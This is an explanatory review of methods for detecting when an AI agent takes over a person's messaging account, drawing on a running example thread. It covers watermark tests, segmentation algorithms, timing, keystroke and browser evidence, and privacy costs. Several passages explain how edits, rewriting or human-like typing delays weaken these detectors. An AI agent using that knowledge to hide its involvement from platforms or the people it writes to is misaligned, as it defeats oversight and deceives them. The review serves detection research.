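A watermark that is easy to detect in one message can be missed when the whole thread is tested. Suppose the 60-token AI message is part of a 2,000-token thread, and people wrote the other 1,940 tokens. The thread still has 21 more green tokens than expected by chance, but the standard deviation has grown from 3.35 to 19.4. The z-score falls to about 1.1, which a thread without any AI text would reach or exceed about one time in seven.

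| Tokens tested | Green tokens expected by chance | Green tokens found | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (the AI message alone) | 15 | 36 | 6.3 |
| 200 | 50 | 71 | 3.4 |
| 500 | 125 | 146 | 2.2 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 521 | 1.1 |

The verifier can fix this by testing each message separately. A 2,000-token thread might have 33 messages of 60 tokens each. To keep the chance of falsely flagging any message in the thread at about 1%, the verifier would raise the threshold from 2.33 to about 3.4, and the AI message would still score well above it.

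Separate tests can also support a switch just before message 10, where the search in a finished thread has little data. They compare message 10 with a calculated standard instead of with Nadia's other messages. The 17 words in message 10 are about 23 tokens, which would give a z of 3.9 on their own with the green shares above.

A live monitor could also use the watermark, multiplying its evidence by 0.60/0.25, or 2.4, for every green token and by 0.40/0.75, or 0.53, for every red one. In human text the expected multiplier is exactly 1. In AI text the evidence would typically reach 1,000 after about 25 tokens, within the agent's first message. The earlier example with a generic score needed about 15 messages.

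All these figures assume a very strong watermark, and OpenAI's published results suggest a much weaker one. At a target false positive rate of 1%, Rijo reports, OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. If the average score grows with the square root of length, as z does, the 80% figure implies the following rates for shorter texts:

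| Text | Approximate tokens | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Message 7 | 32 | 15% |
| A 60-token message | 60 | 28% |
| All four of the agent's messages | 125 | 57% |

At these rates, a positive result for message 7 would multiply the odds that an AI wrote it by about 15. A negative result would lower the odds by only 14%, because the test misses most messages of that length. Joining consecutive messages before testing helps, as it does with other scores, but the verifier then has to decide which ones to join.

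### How editing weakens the mark

Suppose Nadia's agent drafts the 60-token message and she replaces a quarter of its tokens, scattered at random. The new tokens carry no signal because she chose them without the key. Some of the agent's remaining tokens lose their signal too, because the verifier rebuilds each token's list from the tokens before it and gets the wrong list if one of those has changed.

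A token therefore keeps its signal only if it survives along with every earlier token that its key depends on. If Nadia replaces a share r of the tokens and each key depends on m earlier ones, the surviving share of the signal is

(1 − r)^(m + 1)

With r = 0.25 and m = 1, this is 0.75², or about 56%, and z falls from 6.3 to about 3.5. With m = 5, it is 0.75⁶, or about 18%, and z falls to about 1.1. Editing a quarter of the message then lowers z as much as placing the unedited message in a 2,000-token thread.

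| Key depends on | Signal left after 10% replaced | z | Signal left after 25% replaced | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier tokens | 90% | 5.6 | 75% | 4.7 |
| One earlier token | 81% | 5.1 | 56% | 3.5 |
| Five earlier tokens | 53% | 3.3 | 18% | 1.1 |

The top row is possible if the provider takes its random numbers from a long fixed sequence instead of computing them from the text, as in the schemes Li, Li and Zhang study. In these schemes, an inserted or deleted word shifts everything after it, so the verifier has to compare the text with every position in the sequence, which makes a chance match more likely. If the key instead depends on a single token, the same word always produces the same green list, which makes the pattern easier for an outsider to work out.

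The location of the edits also matters. If Nadia rewrites one block of 15 tokens in the middle of the message, then with a five-token key, the signal is lost from those 15 tokens and the five that follow. Two-thirds of the signal survives, and z is still about 4.2. People often edit chat drafts this way, for example by rewriting the sentence about the collection time, so the table may be too pessimistic for such drafts.

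Even in an unedited message, the verifier may be unable to check the first few tokens for a watermark, because their keys can depend on earlier text in the model's input that the verifier doesn't have, such as the agent's instructions. With a five-token key, this would affect more than a fifth of message 10.

OpenAI's own test suggests that editing has a large effect in practice. According to the title of Rijo's article, detection drops to 17% after 25% of the words change. If the 17% is for 200-token passages, about 43% of the signal survives, which is between the results for one-token and five-token keys.

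### Finding marked stretches with p-values

When the verifier doesn't know where the AI text begins and ends, a change-point search can look for it. Li, Li and Zhang slide a window of 20 tokens along the text and compute a p-value at each position. To do this, they score the window with the real key and with many random keys:

p = (1 + number of random keys that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random keys)

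With 99 random keys, p is 0.01 if none of them scores as high as the real key and 0.41 if 40 of them do. In human text all p-values are about equally likely, while in watermarked text most of them are close to zero.

The method then looks for the split at which the p-values on the two sides differ most. For m positions and a split after position t, it calculates

S(t) = [t × (m − t) / m^1.5] × D

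D is the largest gap between the two sides in the share of p-values below any level. If 90% of the p-values on one side are below 0.05 and only 5% on the other, D is at least 0.85. The factor in front of D gives less weight to splits near either end, like the square root in the CUSUM statistic. D compares whole distributions instead of averages, which is useful because the strength of the watermark varies from one sentence to the next.

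To find several switches, the method uses seeded binary segmentation, which examines overlapping stretches of fixed lengths. For a 500-token text, these lengths are 500, 354, 250 and so on, down to about 50. Neighbouring windows share most of their tokens, so a run of low p-values can arise by chance. The method therefore tests each candidate split against versions of the sequence reassembled from random blocks of 20 p-values, which keeps neighbours together. It then chooses among the significant splits in the same way as the narrowest-over-threshold search.

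Li, Li and Zhang tested this method on 500-token texts from GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and Llama 3 8B with one, two or four switches between watermarked and ordinary text. It worked better with the Gumbel-max scheme than with inverse transform sampling, in which one random number picks a word from a shuffled list. Texts with four switches were the hardest. The search also reported switches that didn't exist. In one text that was watermarked throughout, a stretch where the watermark was weak led it to report a switch after about 157 tokens.

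### Giving more weight to improbable words

Improbable tokens carry the most evidence, so a test can count them more heavily. In *Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models*, Li, Liu and Li (2025) weight each token in a Gumbel-max text by (1 − P)/P, where P is the token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.11, one with 0.5 gets 1, and one with 0.05 gets 19.

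P depends on the prompt, which the verifier usually doesn't have. Li, Liu and Li therefore estimate P from the preceding words of the text alone, starting from an empty prompt, because they reason that the missing prompt matters mainly at the beginning. A mistaken estimate close to zero would produce a very large weight, so they average each estimate with a preset value.

In tests on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the weighted version divided texts more accurately than the unweighted one for every number of switches. The empty prompt worked about as well as a carefully estimated one, and sometimes better. For a thread, the verifier could also include Tom's messages as context. But a personal agent may also have read Nadia's calendar and instructions, and a verifier without them would underestimate how probable some of the agent's word choices were.

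### Searching for temporary departures

When an agent covers for Nadia during a meeting, the scores rise and later return to their old level. Statisticians call this an epidemic change point, after the course of an outbreak. Bonnerjee, Roy and Karmakar (2025), in *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models*, use the idea in a method called WISER, which looks for whole marked stretches instead of treating each end as a separate switch. It has four steps:

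1. Divide a text of n tokens into blocks of about √n tokens and add up the watermark scores in each block.
2. Keep the blocks whose totals are higher than the largest total that an unmarked text would be likely to produce.
3. Join neighbouring blocks, discard groups that are too small, and extend the remaining ones a little on both sides.
4. Search near both ends of each group for the exact boundaries.

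The last step chooses the boundaries that make the following sum over the tokens outside the stretch as small as possible:

Σ (score − human average − margin)

Suppose human tokens score 1 on average, watermarked tokens score 2, and the margin is 0.3. Outside the stretch, each human token then adds an average of −0.3 to the sum, and each watermarked token adds 0.7. The sum grows if the stretch is too short, because positive terms are left outside it, or too long, because negative terms are removed from the sum. The boundaries that minimize the sum therefore lie close to the true ones.

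Bonnerjee and colleagues generated 2,500-token continuations of news articles with six models. Each text contained five watermarked stretches. They measured accuracy by intersection over union (IOU), which divides the overlap between the true and estimated stretches by their combined extent, so that 1 is perfect. With the Gumbel-max watermark, the average IOU was:

| Method | Range across six models |
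|---|---|
| WISER | 0.938 to 0.971 |
| Aligator | 0.649 to 0.874 |
| WaterSeeker | 0.469 to 0.515 |
| Seeded binary segmentation | 0.378 to 0.457 |

Aligator and WaterSeeker are two earlier methods for finding marked text. Aligator's main fault was reporting many stretches that weren't there.

The poor result for seeded binary segmentation depends partly on the measure. On the same texts, the method scored 0.938 to 0.981 on the Rand index, the measure that both papers on p-values use. The Rand index is the share of token pairs that a method correctly puts in the same stretch or in different ones. In a long text, most pairs are far apart and easy to get right, so a method can score well while placing the boundaries badly. IOU is more useful than the Rand index for detecting a handoff.

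WISER's accuracy fell sharply when Bonnerjee and colleagues edited the text. They replaced words with synonyms, inserted words or deleted words at random positions, affecting 10% or 25% of the tokens. The watermark keys were computed from the previous five tokens. The table shows the average IOU for two small models, OPT-125M and Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B. The bottom row shows results for a version of the search that is given the true number of stretches.

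| Method | OPT, 10% edited | OPT, 25% edited | LLaMA, 10% edited | LLaMA, 25% edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISER | 0.649 | 0.352 | 0.825 | 0.494 |
| WaterSeeker | 0.276 | 0.247 | 0.282 | 0.267 |
| Seeded binary segmentation | 0.017 | 0.144 | 0.029 | 0.003 |
| Aligator | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| Number of stretches known | 0.773 | 0.359 | 0.894 | 0.741 |

The decline fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a five-token key keeps 53% of the signal after 10% of the tokens change and 18% after 25%. WISER's precision stayed above 0.91 in all four tests, so nearly all the stretches it reported were real. Its recall, the share of true stretches it found, was below 0.38. The version that was given the number of stretches had a recall of only about 0.4. The IOU figures probably describe mainly the stretches the methods found, which would make WISER look better than it was.

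A short handoff in a long thread would be hard for WISER to detect even without edits. In a 2,000-token thread, its blocks would be about 45 tokens long, so a 60-token message would fill little more than one block, and the third step might discard it. In simulations with three marked stretches, WISER could count them reliably only when the gaps between them were longer than about √n tokens. The verifier could instead use the messages as blocks, though messages of different lengths would need different thresholds.

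### Locating the words that survive

An investigator may also want to know which words in an edited message still come from the AI. Blanchet, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts*, study how far this is possible. They distinguish three tasks:

- **Detection** establishes that some of the text still carries the mark.
- **Discovery** finds some of the marked tokens with few false claims.
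- **Classification** labels nearly every token correctly.

They prove that discovery is harder than detection. They also prove that classification is impossible for any method that judges each token by its own score, however long the text is. Such a method can find nearly all the marked tokens only by accepting weak evidence, and many human tokens score equally well by chance.

With Gumbel-max watermarking, about two of the 1,940 human tokens in a thread will have a U above 0.999 by chance. A watermarked token has only a 0.2% chance of such a high U if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, but a 63% chance if that probability was 0.001. A method that tests single tokens can therefore identify a few rare words with confidence, but it provides little evidence about words like "the" or "tomorrow".

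Blanchet and colleagues propose SPOT, a method for discovery. It tries a series of cutoffs for U, estimates the share of false claims at each, and chooses the cutoff that identifies the most tokens while keeping that share below a target. If 20 tokens in the thread were above 0.999, about two of them would be there by chance, so the estimated false share would be 10%. In tests with random substitutions, insertions and deletions, SPOT located the surviving marks more accurately than WISER, which assumes long unbroken stretches.

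The impossibility result is less serious for detecting handoffs than it sounds, because it applies to methods that judge each token separately. The words in a message are all sent together, so a detector can combine the watermark evidence from all of them. This can show that an AI probably drafted the message even when nobody can tell which words Nadia changed.

SPOT also needs an estimate of the share of tokens that still carry the watermark. With green lists, a simple estimate is the surplus of green tokens divided by the surplus in pure AI text. In the 2,000-token thread, 521 tokens (26.05%) are green, so the estimate is (26.05 − 25) / (60 − 25), or 3%. This estimate is correct, but its standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, so the thread could just as well contain no AI text. After editing, the estimate measures only the surviving signal. For a message that an AI wrote in full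 and Nadia then edited, the estimate could be 56% or 18%, depending on the kind of key.

A provider might also want a watermark to reveal later edits, but an ordinary one does this poorly. When Nadia replaces a word, a five-token key leaves six tokens without any signal, which is too short a gap to recognise. In the running example, nearly all edited six-token stretches would have at most three green tokens, but so would more than a third of untouched ones. Making the mark more fragile wouldn't be enough, because a text that has lost its mark looks the same as one that never had one. A workable design would need both a durable mark to show that an AI once produced the text and a fragile one that breaks when anyone changes it. If only the durable mark remained, the verifier would know that someone had edited the message, but not who.

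### What a mark shows about control

Like other evidence from wording, a watermark can indicate where the words came from but not who was in control.

| What happened | Watermark | Who decided to send it |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia pastes in a chatbot's description of the scratch | Likely | Nadia |
| Nadia writes in Portuguese and sends Claude's translation | Likely | Nadia |
| Nadia corrects the price in her agent's draft and sends it | Likely | Nadia |
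| Nadia dictates a message for the agent to send later | Little or none | Agent |
| The agent writes and sends a message with an unmarked model | None | Agent |

Anthropic explains that Claude chooses every word of a translation, so the whole text carries the watermark. Someone who has Claude translate all their messages could therefore control the entire conversation and still look like an AI agent throughout. When Claude only proofreads, nearly all the words remain the person's own, and the corrections may be too few to detect. According to Anthropic, the watermark doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

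An edit can also reverse the meaning of a message while barely weakening its watermark. Suppose the agent's 60-token draft accepts Tom's offer, and Nadia inserts "not" before sending it. With a five-token key, the inserted word disrupts the five tokens after it, and z falls only from about 6.3 to about 5.7. The test would still attribute the message to an AI, although the decision to refuse was entirely Nadia's.

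A missing mark is even weaker evidence, because the message may be too short, the model may have no watermark, or the verifier may have used the wrong provider's key. Someone who wants to hide an AI's involvement can also weaken most marks by rewriting the text.

The most informative result would be no watermark in messages 1 to 6 and a clear one in messages 7 to 10. That would be good evidence that the source of the words changed after message 6, but an agent might have taken over or Nadia might have started pasting in replies from a chatbot when her meeting began. Multi-bit schemes such as *XMark* could in principle help to distinguish these cases, because they hide a short message in the text that could indicate whether the words came from a chat window or from an agent with permission to send. But Anthropic's mark contains no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation,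 and OpenAI's detector reports only whether it found an OpenAI watermark.

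## Timing, typing and session evidence

How each message was entered might show whether an agent took over at message 7 or Nadia began pasting in a chatbot's replies. A watermark that starts at that message can't distinguish the two. Agents press keys and move the pointer differently from people, and they may be active at different times. This evidence comes from entering and sending the message, so it indicates who is in control more directly than the wording does.

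### Accounts that mix people and software

Researchers faced this problem on Twitter long before language models could hold a conversation. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018) uses a 2010 definition by Chu and colleagues, who described a "cyborg" account as a "bot-assisted human or human-assisted bot". It was never clear how much automation an account needed to count as a cyborg. A person who schedules tweets in advance might qualify, as might a BBC account that posts automatically with occasional human oversight. *Detecting Influence Campaigns in Social Networks Using the Ising Model* (2018) describes a more deliberate kind, in which one person manages dozens of otherwise automated accounts.

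Early bot detectors computed features for a whole account and gave the account a single label. *The Rise of Social Bots* (2014) lists timing among these features, along with sentiment and statistics about followers and posts. The reasoning for using timing was that automated accounts run on job schedulers, which start tasks at fixed times. But *Broker Bots* (2014), a study of Twitter during major news events, found that the gaps between tweets had similar averages and standard deviations for bots and other accounts.

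A little human help made detection harder still. In the experiment described in *Social Bots* (2017), people wrote the posts for about 30 networked Twitter accounts, while software published them, retweeted other posts and collected followers. The accounts evaded important indicators used by BotOrNot, a bot detector of the time. According to *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, any human engagement was enough to throw off models based on account features. One likely reason is that these features average over all of an account's activity, so a few hours of human use can make weeks of automation look less mechanical.

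Puzzles that only humans should be able to solve don't help either, since a cyborg account has a human who can solve them. *SOK* (2021) mentions Jeff Yan's more promising proposal to compare the human and machine elements of the same account, which is close to looking for a handoff.

### Autonomous and prompted agents on Moltbook

In January 2026 a forum called Moltbook opened for AI agents only. This reversed the usual question, because observers wanted to know which agents were posting on their own and which had been told to by a person. People could take part in several ways. A security breach revealed that about 17,000 human accounts ran the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and that anyone could post as any of them.

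Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use timing to distinguish agents' autonomous posts from those prompted by humans. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, which wakes an agent on a schedule called a heartbeat. On Moltbook the interval was at least four hours. At each heartbeat the agent read the site, decided whether to post and went dormant again. A person could prompt an agent at any time, so Li took regular gaps between posts as a sign of autonomy and irregular gaps as a sign of human prompting.

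The measure of regularity is the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

Dividing by the average makes it possible to compare accounts that post at different rates. Two invented accounts, each with five posts, show how it works:

| Account | Gaps between posts (hours) | Average | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
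| Follows a four-hour heartbeat but skips one post | 4, 4, 8, 4 | 5 | 1.73 | 0.35 |
| Posts when its owner has time | 0.5, 1, 17.5, 1 | 5 | 7.22 | 1.44 |

Both accounts post every five hours on average, but the gaps between the second account's posts are about four times as variable. Posts at random moments, with a steady average rate, would give a value of about 1.

Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over 14 days. The calculation used only posts, because an agent can comment immediately when someone mentions it, whatever its heartbeat. It also left out gaps of less than a second, which probably came from duplicate posts. Only 9,838 accounts (about 18%) had the required minimum of five posts.

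| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

Li also traced six themes that had made the site famous, including claims of consciousness and a mock religion about crustaceans. None began with an account in the autonomous group, although Li couldn't classify two of the first posters by their timing.

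### How well the shutdown supports the labels

Nobody has a record of which posts people prompted, so Li used an indirect check. The breach took Moltbook offline on 31 January, and when it returned on 3 February every agent needed new login credentials. Li reasoned that agents under active human direction would return first, because their owners would notice the outage and log them in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

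Three problems weaken this check. The 36.9% conflicts with the 54.8% that Li reports elsewhere for the same category. Li calls the outage a 44-hour shutdown, but the stated start and end times are about 68 hours apart. Li also gives a contrary explanation for another result, a rise in the autonomous share to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February, saying that heartbeat agents resumed before human operators did because they needed no manual setup.

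The outage could also make an account look irregular. Suppose an agent posted exactly every four hours for three days before the outage and three days after it. Its coefficient of variation would be 0 without the outage, about 1.3 with a 44-hour gap and about 1.8 with a 68-hour gap. Li describes removing very short gaps but doesn't mention removing this long one. Any account that posted before the outage and came back within six hours would have this gap in its record, but the many accounts that joined later would not. This could explain part of the difference between the early returners and everyone else.

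Other evidence didn't support the labels. Li searched the posts for promotional language, phrases that report a completed task and forced talk about being an AI. These markers weren't significantly associated with timing (P = 0.20, meaning chance alone would produce an association at least this strong about one time in five). Neither were the characteristics of the owners' Twitter accounts (P = 0.42). Li interprets this to mean that timing and content capture different sides of human influence. The results fit equally well with the possibility that one of them doesn't measure human influence at all. Li acknowledges that a proper test would need agents whose prompting the researchers control.

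### Software can be irregular too

A later study of the same site found irregular timing even where a human could not have been typing. For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. Of the 100 most active agents that were still active at the end of that period, 99 had irregular timing, defined as a coefficient of variation of 0.7 or more. The busiest agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. About a quarter of all the gaps were shorter than one second.

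These agents worked in rapid bursts separated by idle periods. Many short gaps and a few long ones produce a high coefficient of variation, as also happens when a person is active for an evening and then sleeps.

Unlike Li, Zerhoudi and colleagues combined posts with comments and looked only at the busiest agents, so their result doesn't show that Li misclassified any particular account. It does show that software can produce irregular timing. A program that reacts to other people's posts will post as unevenly as they do, and one that works through a batch of tasks will post in bursts.

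A change of schedule has a similar effect. Using archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the site changed the heartbeat from every four hours to every 30 minutes on 5 February. This was in the middle of Li's 14 days. An agent that posted at every heartbeat for one day on each schedule would have six gaps of four hours and 48 gaps of half an hour. Its coefficient of variation would be 0 on each day alone but 1.24 over both, so it would be placed in the human-influenced group even though it posted exactly on schedule.

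### Dating a handoff from message times

Even a correct label for an account doesn't show when control changed. In Nadia's thread, the gaps between her account's messages are 5, 1, 21, 17, 4, 28, 1, 3 and 2 minutes. Their coefficient of variation is 1.05, which is just inside Li's human-influenced range and doesn't reveal that her agent sent four of the messages. The coefficient is 0.82 for Nadia's messages alone and 0.41 for her agent's.

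Li's label depends on how long an account is observed. Extending the observation from 10 to 14 days lowered the autonomous share by 4.7 percentage points, because some accounts that had looked regular proved irregular over the longer period. Some of their owners may have started prompting their agents partway through, but a single number per account can't show that change.

A change-point search on the gaps between messages could in principle locate the switch, but the agent's side of Nadia's thread has only three gaps. Those gaps also depend partly on Tom, since the agent can't answer him until he writes. The delay between Tom's message and the reply would be a better measure, because an agent might answer within seconds all day, while Nadia's delays depend on meetings and sleep. But a sudden run of quick replies might only mean that her meeting had ended and she was holding her phone.

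Very fast writing is stronger evidence, and it can be measured for a single message. In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) divided the length of each Moltbook item by the time since the same agent's previous one. An agent called Dominus posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after another comment, or about 1,400 characters per second. Nobody could have typed it in that time, although a person could have asked the agent for it or prepared the text in advance. Ordinary timing neither proves automation nor rules it out, as Lewis notes of an earlier post by Dominus. Message 8 in Nadia's thread has 31 words and comes about a minute after message 7, which is an ordinary typing speed.

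### How agents type, scroll and click

A website can record more than the time of each message. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website that logged every key press, paste, scroll and mouse movement. They used it to study browsing agents, which operate a web browser on a user's behalf. Seven agents made 1,000 visits each, divided among three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and writing a reply in a forum. For comparison, 56 students did each task three times on their own computers.

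The differences in typing were large. Times in the table are averages in milliseconds.

| Visitor | How it enters text | Gap between keys | Time holding a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Types | 120 | 97 |
| Skyvern | Inserts most of a long text at once, then types the last 20 characters | 9.5 | 11 |
| Browser Use | Types | 5.3 | 10 |
| Manus | Types | 1.4 | 53 |
| Claude for Chrome | Fills the field directly, but types if told to | 0.6 | 0.9 |
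| ChatGPT Agent | Pastes with a keyboard shortcut | – | 67 |
| Comet | Pastes | – | 3 |
| Atlas | Pastes | – | – |

People also typed less evenly. The gaps between their keystrokes had a standard deviation of about 79 milliseconds and a coefficient of variation of 0.65, compared with coefficients of 0.04 to 0.30 for the four agents that typed.

The AI agents Skyvern and Manus deleted text at rates similar to those of people fixing mistakes, which made corrections a less reliable sign of human typing. Skyvern repeatedly typed an answer, deleted it and typed another version, while Manus pressed delete before filling in a field.

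Mouse movement was a clearer signal. People moved the pointer continuously across the page, whereas the agents jumped straight to the place they clicked. The agents also scrolled in jumps. People's scrolling was generally longer and more varied than the agents', although ChatGPT Agent scrolled further and for longer than people did.

A classifier using these behaviours identified the seven agents and the people almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.999. When Wang and colleagues tested it on a task missing from its training data, F1 fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for the flight booking. A classifier trained on shopping sessions may therefore do badly on a chat.

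*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) shows why older bot detectors miss these agents. Three classifiers that could answer only "human" or "bot" classified between 30% and 39% of agent sessions as human. Adding a third category for agents removed the errors, and the rate of mouse events and the share of clicks where the pointer jumped to its target were enough to identify every agent session. However, all the agent sessions came from Claude controlling Chrome through the same automation tool, so these features may partly describe that tool.

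### What typing shows about control

Typing evidence has a known weakness as a test of authorship. *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (2026) points out that a student who retypes a ChatGPT draft leaves the same kind of timing record as one who composes the essay. This weakness matters much less for detecting a handoff, because someone who retypes a chatbot's words and sends them still controls the account.

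Pasting is more ambiguous. It was the most informative feature for the classifier that combined behaviour with browser details, but people also paste addresses, links and text from chatbots into chats. The surrounding actions would help show who pasted. If the pointer moves smoothly to the text box before the paste and to the send button afterwards, Nadia probably did it herself. If it jumps to both, an agent probably did.

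This could help distinguish between the two explanations for a watermark in messages 7 to 10. It wouldn't settle cases where Nadia approves a draft with a single click, because the record would show a human click but not whether she had read the draft.

### Traces in the browser and the connection

Browsers also reveal technical details such as screen size, installed fonts and software version, which together form a browser fingerprint. The FP-Agent classifier reached an F1 of only 0.82 using these details alone. Several agents had identical fingerprints when they ran on the same computer, because the details mostly describe the machine. If Nadia's agent works in her own browser, the fingerprint may not change at the handoff. The experiment couldn't show whether it would, since the students used different computers from the agents.

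Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, sent six agents through a seven-page test site 30 times each and compared them with 30 people and three web crawlers, which are programs that collect pages automatically. They used four kinds of evidence: the timing of requests to the server, the opening exchange that sets up encryption, the headers that describe the browser in each request, and behaviour on the page.

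| Evidence | Accuracy across visitors | F1 for people |
|---|---|---|
| Request timing | 85.7% | 0.54 |
| Encryption setup | 76.7% | 0.97 |
| Request headers | 82.0% | 0.95 |
| Behaviour on the page | 100% | 1.00 |

Timing was worst at recognising people, which fits the trouble with timing on Moltbook. The high scores for people in the middle rows need some caution. To protect participants' privacy, the researchers had them all use one of their own laptops, so the classifier may have learned to recognise that laptop. When Kang and colleagues removed features that could identify the source of a connection, the F1 for people from encryption setup fell from 0.97 to 0.84. Behaviour still separated every class. (The behavioural results leave out the crawlers, which don't interact with a page.)

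Here, ChatGPT's agent typed character by character and Skyvern entered text without pressing any keys, roughly the reverse of what Wang and colleagues saw in the FP-Agent experiment. The versions, settings and tasks were different, so a list of each agent's typical behaviour could soon be out of date.

Technical traces have the advantage of speed. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) combined network, header and browser details from single requests to distinguish all six agents in their study from people and from one another, including agents that ran on the user's own machine. Attempts to disguise an agent often made it easier to detect. Some agents still got past every anti-bot system in the study, so existing defences weren't using the available evidence.

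### Short observation windows

To detect a handoff quickly, a platform has to classify a small amount of behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested windows from five seconds to three minutes, starting from the visitor's first action. Accuracy levelled off after about three minutes with behaviour alone and after about one minute with browser fingerprints added. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, the combined evidence reached an F1 above 0.60 after three requests. Technical traces contributed most at the start, and behaviour improved the result as actions accumulated. The F1 for request timing stayed at about 0.30 throughout the early part of a visit.

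Neither study tested a switch within a session, since one person or one agent controlled each visit throughout. The results therefore show how quickly a classifier can label a new visitor as a person or an agent, but not how quickly it can detect a change of control. If the classifier uses every action since the visit began, the earlier behaviour could mask a switch, just as old messages can mask one in a text classifier's input.

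A platform could instead examine the actions that produced each message. Text scores are weakest on short messages, but even message 3, with four words, takes around 20 key presses. The gap between presses averages 120 milliseconds for people and less than 10 for agents, so 20 presses might be enough to tell which of them entered the message. A running sum over several messages could handle less clear cases, as it does for text scores.

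The idea needs testing on real chats, where the record would be messier. Dictation, suggested replies and predictive keyboards let people enter text without ordinary typing, and phones have no mouse movements to record. Nadia might also scroll through the conversation while her agent writes in the same window, which would mix human and automated actions much as cyborg accounts did.

Agents may also become harder to recognise. Browser Use's source code sets a fixed delay between keys, which a developer could replace with delays drawn from human typing. Wang and colleagues expect such imitation to weaken the features they found. Kang and colleagues argue that copying human behaviour, request timing and network traces all at once would take a lot of resources, but they left testing such an adversary to future work.

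### Who can collect the data, and the privacy cost

Apart from the message times, this data comes from a script on the web page or from the chat app itself, so the company that runs the service is best placed to collect it. A security company that protects a website may see the connection, but that doesn't guarantee detection. When Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free protection against AI bots, it fully blocked only Manus. Manus was on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so the block probably relied on Manus identifying itself. Some agents sign their requests to identify themselves, but signing is voluntary.

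Some agents never open the chat page. The OpenClaw agent in WPP's test connected to WhatsApp as a linked device, so it would produce no typing or mouse movement to record. The platform would instead need to identify which device sent each message and whether a person or a program was using it.

Data that can distinguish Nadia from an agent can also distinguish her from other people. Kang and colleagues cite a study by Crichton and colleagues of browsing by more than 150,000 people over two years. Users lost 78% to 85% of their anonymity within the first 60 seconds of a new session. Combining behaviour with browser fingerprints identified people among 100,000 users with an F1 of 0.869. A platform that recorded such data to find handoffs could therefore recognise someone who had logged out or opened a second account. It would also have to monitor everyone to find the few accounts that switch.

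The researchers limited this risk in their experiments. Wang and colleagues hashed the students' network addresses and turned off scripts that collected identifying details. Kang and colleagues let participants enter false email addresses. All participants in both studies had consented. A chat service could reduce the intrusion by analysing typing on Nadia's device, sending only a score to its servers and deleting the raw record. But it would then have to trust software on a device that she or her agent controls.

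## Error rates on mixed text and the limits of detection

Typing and session data usually stay with the company that runs the service, so Tom, an employer or a court may have only the text. Most published accuracy figures for text detectors come from passages that a person or an AI wrote alone. Detectors make more mistakes when both have contributed to the same passage. If handoffs are rare, even a detector with a low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

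### Alternating and blended text

When a person and an AI write a text together, they may take turns or rework each other's sentences. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) calls the first kind of text heterogeneous and the second homogeneous. If Nadia writes two sentences of a message and an AI adds a third, every word has one author and a detector can look for the boundary. If she types "theres a scratch by the pedal sorry" and a chatbot returns "Please note the small scratch near the pedal", the information is hers but most of the wording isn't. Labelling each word as human or AI then makes little sense, and a detector can at best estimate how much the AI changed.

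An agent that takes over an account writes whole messages, so it produces alternating text. Blended text mostly comes from people who use an AI as an editor or who correct an agent's drafts, and they usually still decide what to send. A detector that can't tell blended text from alternating text will report handoffs that never happened.

### How detectors handle edited text

Detectors available in 2024 did not respond consistently to mixed text. That year, in *LLM-as-a-Coauthor*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues tested 12 detectors on MixSet, a collection they built of 3,600 mixed texts of 50 to 250 words. In some texts, GPT-4 or Llama 2 had polished, rewritten or completed human writing. In the rest, eight people had revised AI writing by hand. Most of the detectors labelled between 30% and 70% of the texts in a given group as AI, which is close to guessing. The researchers then retrained four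 detectors to sort texts into human, AI and mixed. The best, Radar, had an average F1 of 0.775, and the others scored about 0.3 or below. Radar's F1 was only 0.43 to 0.51 on the texts that people had revised by hand, which most resemble an agent's drafts after Nadia has corrected them.

PAN ran a much larger test in 2025. Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, describe how 22 teams sorted 140,756 texts into six categories:

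- a person wrote the text
- a person wrote it and an AI polished it
- an AI wrote it and an AI then made it look more human
- a person began it and an AI continued
- the two wrote different parts throughout
- an AI wrote it and a person edited it

Averaged across the six categories, the best system correctly identified 64.5% of texts, compared with 48.3% for the organisers' baseline and about 17% for guessing. On a separate task without mixed texts, the same team's detector missed 1.8% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 0.6% of human ones. None of the categories covers unedited AI text, which is what an agent sends when it works alone. The 64.5% therefore measures how well a system recognises kinds of collaboration, which is harder than finding an agent's messages.

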